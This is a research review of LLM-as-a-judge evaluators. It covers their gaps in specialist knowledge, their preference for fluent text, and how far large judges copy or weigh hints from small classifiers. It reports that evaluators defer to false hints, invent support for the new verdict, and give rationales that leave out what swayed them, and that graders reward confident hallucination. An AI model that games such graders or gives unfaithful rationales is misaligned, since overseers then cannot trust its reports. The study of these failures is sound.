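An evaluator that has never learned the safe dose of a drug for dogs will make mistakes when a verdict depends on that dose, but may do well otherwise. Retrieval is the obvious remedy, and fine-tuning looks less promising. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library that the model had probably never seen, then tested it on questions very similar to those it was trained on.

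The model answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, answered another 37.8% correctly but with extra details, and got 18.4% wrong. Its answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. GPT-4 sorted the answers by comparing them with the references, so it could not check against the library's documentation whether the extra details were true. In further tests, the model struggled to recall the new information and reason about it. Porwal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone does not reliably prevent hallucination in a specialist field.

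This is modest evidence about evaluators. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, the training set was small, and the researchers adjusted only about 1% of the model's parameters. More importantly, they tested whether the model could answer questions, whereas a judge only has to recognise whether a given answer is right, which Kalai and colleagues argue is easier. A fine-tuned model might spot a wrong function name in an answer even if it could not have produced the right one.

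Even so, a classifier such as DistilBERT, with about a hundredth of Llama-2-7B's parameters, is unlikely to store many specialist facts. It could learn facts that recur in its labelled examples and clues that often accompany wrong answers, but neither would help with a drug that the examples never mention.

### A preference for fluent text

An evaluator with enough knowledge to identify the right answer can still choose a better-written wrong one. The trained judges may have done this on LLMBar's misleading pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* also warns that judges may overvalue fluent but weak reasoning and favour longer answers.

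A direct test would be to change an answer's style but keep its error. If a judge rejects "Chocolate is safe for dogs" but accepts the same claim in a polished paragraph, retrieving a page on chocolate poisoning may not be enough. Asking for separate accuracy and style scores could help more.

Small classifiers can learn to resist misleading wording by training on adversarial replies, as DEB did. But a classifier trained only on such replies may still accept a fluent, relevant reply that contains a false claim.

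Evaluators can pass this preference on to the models they grade. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, four of which use language models as graders, and note that such graders may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. The grading instructions for one of the four, WildBench, suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Training models to do well on such tests would reward hallucination.

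### Shared blind spots

If a judge and a chatbot were trained on similar data, they may have learned the same errors, and the judge may then approve the chatbot's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns of such shared failures and of judges preferring the output of related models, but it does not estimate how often either occurs.

Panels of judges provide some indirect evidence. Voting reduces errors that judges make independently. If three judges are each right 89% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority should be right in 0.89³ + 3 × 0.89² × 0.11 = 96.6% of cases. When Laddha and colleagues combined their best judges in groups of three, accuracy rose by only 0.06 points. Debate between judges lowered accuracy in every set-up they tried. Their judges must therefore have made many of the same errors, but ambiguous questions or faulty reference labels could have caused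 these instead of shared false beliefs.

Results from medicine are similar but harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that panels brought only limited improvement. In the comparison on clinicians' questions, a panel of LLMs had a correlation of −0.067 with the specialists, well below those of Gemini and Claude. Shared errors could explain this, but so could the inclusion of weaker judges. The commercial models in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* often disagreed with one another, so they cannot share all their errors.

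These panels show whether judges share errors with other judges. To test whether a judge shares the errors of the model it is judging, researchers could have models from two families write answers and then judge all of them. If models from the same family share blind spots, each judge would miss more of its own family's errors than the other judge would. The SLMJury data contain Qwen and Llama models in both roles, but those judges also saw the correct answers, which should hide most blind spots.

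The remedy is a judge that differs from the model it checks, and a small classifier meets that condition only if its labels come from a source other than that model. MedVAL's small judges, for example, learned from GPT-4o's ratings. DRE's classifier learned partly from replies that GPT-4 wrote, and a language model checked each of these before people checked a sample. If the checking model accepted a reply that made no sense, the classifier could have learned to treat that reply as good.

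## Does the large evaluator weigh the small model's signal or copy it?

DRE and similar methods put a small model's verdict into a large evaluator's prompt. An evaluator that simply copies this hint makes the same mistakes as the small model and costs far more to run. The combination beats the small model only if the evaluator corrects more wrong verdicts than it spoils right ones. For a task with two labels:

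combined accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the small model's accuracy, k is the share of its right labels that the evaluator keeps, and c is the share of its wrong labels that the evaluator corrects. Suppose the small model labels 100 replies and gets 90 right. An evaluator that copies every label also gets 90 right, while one that keeps 88 of the right labels and corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones gets 92.

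An evaluator weighs the small model's signal if it relies on it as much as the signal's reliability justifies. If the small model is right with probability r on either label, its verdict should multiply the odds of the label it gives by r / (1 − r). Suppose the evaluator by itself puts the odds that reply A is good at 4 to 1, and the small model labels it bad. If the small model is 90% accurate, the odds fall to 4 to 9, and the evaluator should change its verdict. If it is only 60% accurate, the odds fall to 8 to 3, and the evaluator should not. This calculation assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. If they tend to fail on the same replies, the signal should count for less.

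### SuperContext

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this idea, called SuperContext, in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners*. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, an encoder with 334 million parameters, on one task at a time. They then put its predicted label and confidence into the prompt for ChatGPT (which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time) or Llama-2-7B.

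None of the eight classification tasks involves scoring a free-form reply, but some resemble parts of evaluation. Deciding whether a sentence is grammatical means judging a candidate text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another is similar to checking a summary against its source. Labelling a film review as positive or negative resembles evaluation less. The test examples came from different collections than the training examples, so they were unfamiliar to the small model.

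| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large alone | 79.86 |
| ChatGPT alone | 66.67 |
| ChatGPT with 16 labelled examples | 72.28 |
| SuperContext without the confidence figure | 78.43 |
| SuperContext | 80.05 |

SuperContext raised ChatGPT's score by more than 13 points, but that was only 0.19 points above the small model's. ChatGPT overturned 3.02% of the small model's predictions, and 57.88% of those changes were corrections. If all the remaining changes made right answers wrong, the net gain was 3.02 × (0.5788 − 0.4212), or about 0.48 percentage points. The gain could be higher only if some changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which is impossible in most of these tasks because they have two labels. Even if no change had made a right answer wrong, the gain would have been 1.75 points.

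ChatGPT corrected only about 9% of the small model's errors. A third of its changes were on one task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Only 50.81% of those changes were corrections, so they raised the score by a quarter of a point.

The version without the confidence figure is even stronger evidence of copying. On seven of the eight tasks, its score matched the small model's to two decimal places, so ChatGPT probably repeated nearly every prediction. The exception was a task about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without the confidence figure, ChatGPT scored 77.21 on this task, below the small model's 87.30. With the figure, it scored 87.24 and overturned only 1.10% of the predictions, so seeing the small model's confidence seems to have made ChatGPT follow that model more closely on this task.

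Copying the small model lowered ChatGPT's score by nearly 15 points on one of the 15 test sets. The small model had learned to recognise paraphrases from one collection, and the researchers tested it on pairs of questions from another. On their own, the small model scored 54.36 and ChatGPT scored 69.94. With the small model's help, ChatGPT scored 55.06.

Yang and colleagues also found that the LLMs were more accurate when the small model was more confident. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of model complement each other, but the same pattern would appear if the LLMs were copying the small model, because its confident predictions are more often right.

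Llama's results are hard to interpret. Llama overturned only 0.50% of the small model's predictions, yet its average score was 2.24 points higher. Nearly all of that gain came from the paraphrase task, where the score rose by 17 points although Llama changed only 2.05% of the predictions. If the score is accuracy, a gain that large is impossible, because changing 2.05% of the predictions can raise accuracy by at most 2.05 points.

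### Fewer invented answers and fewer right ones

The claim that SuperContext reduces hallucination rests on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. About half of the questions have no answer in the passage, and for these the model should return a question mark. Inventing an answer instead is a hallucination, but the model is answering questions in this test, not acting as an evaluator. The hint it received was a possible answer from another small model, RoBERTa-large.

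| | ChatGPT alone | SuperContext |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanswerable questions | 32.35% | 54.65% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 79.35% | 60.71% |
| Overall exact matches | 55.82% | 57.68% |

With the hint, ChatGPT correctly declined to answer about 22 more of every 100 unanswerable questions, but correctly answered about 19 fewer of every 100 answerable ones. Greater caution alone could produce this result. A program that always returned a question mark would score 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones.

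However, the extra refusals were better targeted than random ones. Replacing a random 33% of ChatGPT's answers with question marks would also reach 54.65% on the unanswerable questions, but it would lower accuracy on the answerable ones to about 53%, compared with SuperContext's 60.71%. The hint may have helped ChatGPT decide when to abstain, or ChatGPT may have dropped the answers it was already least confident in. A fair comparison would instruct ChatGPT alone to be more cautious until it declined as many unanswerable questions as SuperContext, then measure its accuracy on the answerable ones. It would also include the small model alone, which the published results for this test omit.

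Formatting may also account for some of the improvement. With SuperContext, the share of outputs in the requested format fell from 97% to 85%. The published figures imply that more than half of the badly formatted outputs counted as correct. This would happen if the scoring program treated an unreadable output as a refusal to answer.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. A hospital might accept many unnecessary refusals to avoid one invented answer, while the operator of a search tool might not. The tests of CriticGPT showed a similar trade-off for evaluators that look for flaws.

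### A score and a graph of meaning

The large evaluator is less likely to be copying the small model when the small model is much weaker than the two models combined. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested such a case with chatbot replies in *Emphasising Structured Information*. Their method uses abstract meaning representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of its concepts and the relations between them.

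The graph should help with adversarial replies. In one example, a tourist asks whether a canyon is worth seeing, and the reply is "The movie was really good, it was worth watching it". Both contain "worth", but the graphs connect it to different things. The small model encodes the words and the graph separately, then blends them:

blend = g × words + (1 − g) × graph

The model learns to set g, the weight on the words. A final layer turns the blend into a probability that the reply is good. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then receives the conversation, the reply, this probability and the graph, and scores the reply from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria.

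The table shows GPT-4's Pearson correlations with human ratings on the standard test sets, which contain good replies and randomly chosen bad ones.

| Version | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.358 | 0.367 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4 with the graph only | 0.543 | 0.627 | 0.647 |
| GPT-4 with the score only | 0.529 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| GPT-4 with both | 0.569 | 0.660 | 0.664 |

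If GPT-4 had copied the small model's score, its correlation would have been near 0.36. Adding the score to the graph raised the correlation by only 0.017 to 0.033, so GPT-4 may have given it little weight. With 400 replies in each set, a correlation of 0.543 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.61, so a single gain of this size could easily be due to chance. But the correlation rose for both GPT models on all three datasets, with both random and adversarial bad replies, so a small benefit is plausible.

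The paper's p-values do not help settle this. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if none exists. The paper gives a p-value of 0.2421 for the correlation of 0.529, which would fit a sample of six or seven replies. With 400 replies, the p-value for that correlation would be practically zero. Either the p-values are wrong or they come from a test the paper does not describe.

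Yang and colleagues did not give GPT-4 deliberately wrong scores. They also did not run the same prompt without either addition, so the method's total benefit is uncertain.

### Fusion-Eval and simple averaging

An evaluator that weighs hints well should do better than simple arithmetic on the same hints. *Fusion-Eval* (Shu, Wichers and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. For news summaries, the LLM received scores from three small trained evaluators. One estimates whether the article supports the summary, and the other two, BLEURT and SumBLEURT, predict human ratings. For chatbot replies, the LLM received BLEURT's score and the probability that PaLM 2, a large Google model, assigned to the reply.

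An LLM first wrote a plan that assigned these scores to particular criteria, such as SumBLEURT to coherence. The evaluator then followed the plan eight times for each text, and the researchers averaged its scores.

The table shows agreement with human ratings of overall quality, measured by Kendall's τ for summaries and Spearman's ρ for replies. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the human ratings, minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

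| Method | Summaries (τ) | Replies (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 alone | 0.879 | 0.660 |
| Average of PaLM 2's score and the assistants' scores | 0.895 | 0.737 |
| PaLM 2 given the scores, without a plan | 0.895 | 0.735 |
| PaLM 2 given the scores and a plan | 0.962 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4 given the scores and a plan | 0.946 | 0.774 |

Putting the scores into the prompt worked better than averaging them only with a plan, perhaps because the plan told the LLM which score to use for which criterion. The summary benchmark ranks 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, so the rise from 0.895 to 0.962 means that only about four more pairs were in the right order.

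Shu and colleagues also checked for copying by correlating the final scores with each assistant's scores. The final scores usually correlated most strongly with those of the assistants selected in the plan, but no correlation was perfect. The researchers conclude that the LLM used the assistants to supplement its own judgment.

This check cannot show whether PaLM 2 used the assistants' scores or merely agreed with them. The plan assigned no assistant to fluency, yet PaLM 2's fluency scores correlated at 0.75 with one assistant's scores. Its coherence scores had the same correlation with those of SumBLEURT, which the plan did assign to coherence. Two evaluators that both recognise good summaries will agree even if neither has access to the other's scores. The researchers could have tested for this by correlating the assistants' scores with those PaLM 2 gave without help.

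### What happens when the hint is wrong

Tests that deliberately give the evaluator wrong hints provide better evidence. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An 8-billion-parameter Llama classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 judged these messages with and without the wrong label, which the prompt presented as the result of an earlier attempt.

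GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the classifier's errors when it did not see the classifier's label and 11.26% when it did. It made the same mistake as the classifier on 65.77% of the messages without the label and on 81.53% with it. Most of the shared errors were therefore not copied, and a study that always showed the label would have greatly overestimated copying.

Other judges share errors without seeing one another's verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a model that outputs a decision without an explanation. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that on the errors Jev was most confident about, about 96% of the LLMs' verdicts gave the same wrong answer.

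A simple formula removes the agreement that would have occurred anyway:

net switching = (match with hint − match without hint) / (1 − match without hint)

For the classifier's own errors, net switching is (0.8153 − 0.6577) / (1 − 0.6577), or 46%. Kapetanovic and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. Agreement with the wrong label rose from 11.42% to 18.72%, so net switching was only 8%. GPT-4.1 switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label.

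GPT-4.1 probably followed the classifier's own errors more often than random wrong hints because those errors occurred on harder messages, which GPT-4.1 usually got wrong by itself. An evaluator that weighs evidence should rely more on a hint when it is unsure. But testing with random wrong hints can therefore underestimate how many errors an evaluator would inherit from a real small model.

The experiment did not include the classifier's correct labels. If GPT-4.1 had accepted all of those, the combination would have been right on about 55% of the messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1 alone and 50% for the classifier alone. A combination can therefore be more accurate than either model alone even if the evaluator copies many of the classifier's errors.

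When GPT-4.1 was told to disregard earlier results, the share of correct verdicts that changed to the wrong label fell from 10.18% to 4.29%. But if a hint is supposed to help the evaluator, there is no point in telling the evaluator to disregard it. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce the effect of earlier results.

An evaluator can also change its score in response to a hint without copying or weighing the hint. In another test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5 after seeing a random earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight judges lowered their scores on average, GPT-4.1 by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.71. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to about 4.36, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The prompt also described the text as a revision and numbered the attempt, so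 the earlier score may not have caused the whole drop.

### Following right hints more than wrong ones

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) came closer to a full test by suggesting each possible score in turn for every paper. Llama and Falcon models reviewed 98 health research papers on a scale from 1 to 4. A model that ignored the suggestions would match them 25% of the time. The models matched them in 31.89% of cases, and none repeated all four suggestions for any one paper.

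When the suggestion was the experts' score, the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, gave the right score to 84.4% of the papers, up from 63.9%. This increase is much larger than the small excess of matches across all four suggestions. The models may have weighed the suggestions by recognising which ones fitted the paper, or they may have accepted any suggestion close to their own score, since the papers' scores clustered around 3. Comparing right and wrong suggestions at the same distance from the model's own score could distinguish between these explanations.

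The exact standard for weighing appears in a study of very small models. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave Qwen and Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, and stated how accurate the source was. With four options, a suggestion from a source of accuracy r should change the log-odds of that answer by:

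log(3r / (1 − r))

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The formula for the shift gives zero when the stated accuracy r is 25%, which is pure guessing, and a negative number below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%. They moved away from an answer when the prompt said it was wrong, so they could use negative information if it was explicit.

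Larger models can also follow wrong suggestions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the wrong suggested answer to 74% to 85% of medical questions, though they were answering questions, not judging answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no bandwagon bias (a tendency to follow a reported majority opinion) in LLM judges from 2026, but appeals to authority did affect them. Five decision models did have bandwagon bias. Two of these, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

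Some judges give the supplied information too little weight. Lee and colleagues found that judges rejected reference answers that contradicted what they had learned in training. The form of the hint may matter, because a reference answer can conflict with a fact the judge has already learned, whereas a small model's verdict arrives before the judge has evaluated the output.

### Hints that cause hallucination

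A wrong hint can lead an evaluator to invent evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system had completed a task. Each evaluator assessed a task three times without a hint and three times with a note that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with automatic test results.

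The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The judge did not always rely on decisive evidence, even when it had it. In one case, it confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the task as failed.

Another model compared the judges' records with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes into three types: the judge reached the right conclusion but then deferred to the note, it invented support for the new verdict, or it stopped investigating too soon. Deference accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful changes in the two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and an Opus model. In the two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, the harmful changes were spread across all three types.

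Here the hint led the evaluator to invent support for the verdict, which is evaluator hallucination. This is the most direct evidence that a small model's wrong verdict could increase the hallucinations the model is meant to reduce. It is not conclusive, because the notes claimed to give an expert's confident opinion, whereas a classifier would normally supply a label and a probability. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, notes from an expert had the most effect and notes from an earlier LLM judge had the least, but every source that asserted a belief had a substantial effect.

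A correct hint can change the rationale without supplying the right reasons. In Preiss and Yang's study, the suggested score sometimes led the models to lower a score that had been too high, which brought it into line with the experts' score. Their reviews then covered only about 24% of the weaknesses that the experts had mentioned, compared with 20% when the models kept the high score.

SuperContext and DRE ask the evaluator how much a hint influenced it, but this is not a reliable check. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added labels such as "expert" or "human" to the answers that GPT-4o and Gemini compared. The labels changed some verdicts, but none of the rationales mentioned them.

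### A control experiment

To test whether the evaluator weighs the small model's signal or copies it, researchers could have it score the same replies under five conditions that differ only in the hint: no hint, the small model's real verdict, a correct verdict, an incorrect verdict, and a note that a small model had checked the reply, without its verdict. The last condition would show whether mentioning another check is enough to change the score. Each condition needs several runs because an evaluator's verdict can vary by chance.

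The researchers would also vary the small model's stated accuracy and separate replies that the evaluator finds easy from those it finds hard. For two labels, the main results to expect are:

| Change to the hint | Evaluator that ignores hints | Evaluator that copies | Evaluator that weighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict on an easy reply | Keeps its verdict | Follows the hint | Usually keeps its verdict |
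| Wrong verdict on a hard reply | Keeps its verdict | Follows the hint | Often follows the hint |
| Stated accuracy falls from 90% to 50% | No change | No change | Stops using the hint |

The wrong verdicts should include both random errors and the small model's own mistakes, because GPT-4.1 followed a classifier's real mistakes far more often than random ones. The stated accuracy also has to be true for the replies in the test. If a small model is 90% accurate on its training topics and 60% accurate on new ones, an evaluator that trusts the higher figure will follow too many wrong verdicts on the new topics, even if it weighs them perfectly.

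The combination should then be compared with the small model alone and with a weighted average of the two models' scores, with weights chosen on separate replies. If the average does as well, the prompt does not need to include the small model's verdict. Leaving it out would prevent it from influencing the larger model's rationale, as would a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to the larger model without the verdict.

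Measuring hallucination also requires a rationale from the evaluator. Suppose the small model wrongly labels reply A as bad. The researchers would check whether the evaluator now reports flaws that it did not report without the label, such as a recommendation to visit a vet, and whether reply A contains them. They would do the same when the label is right.
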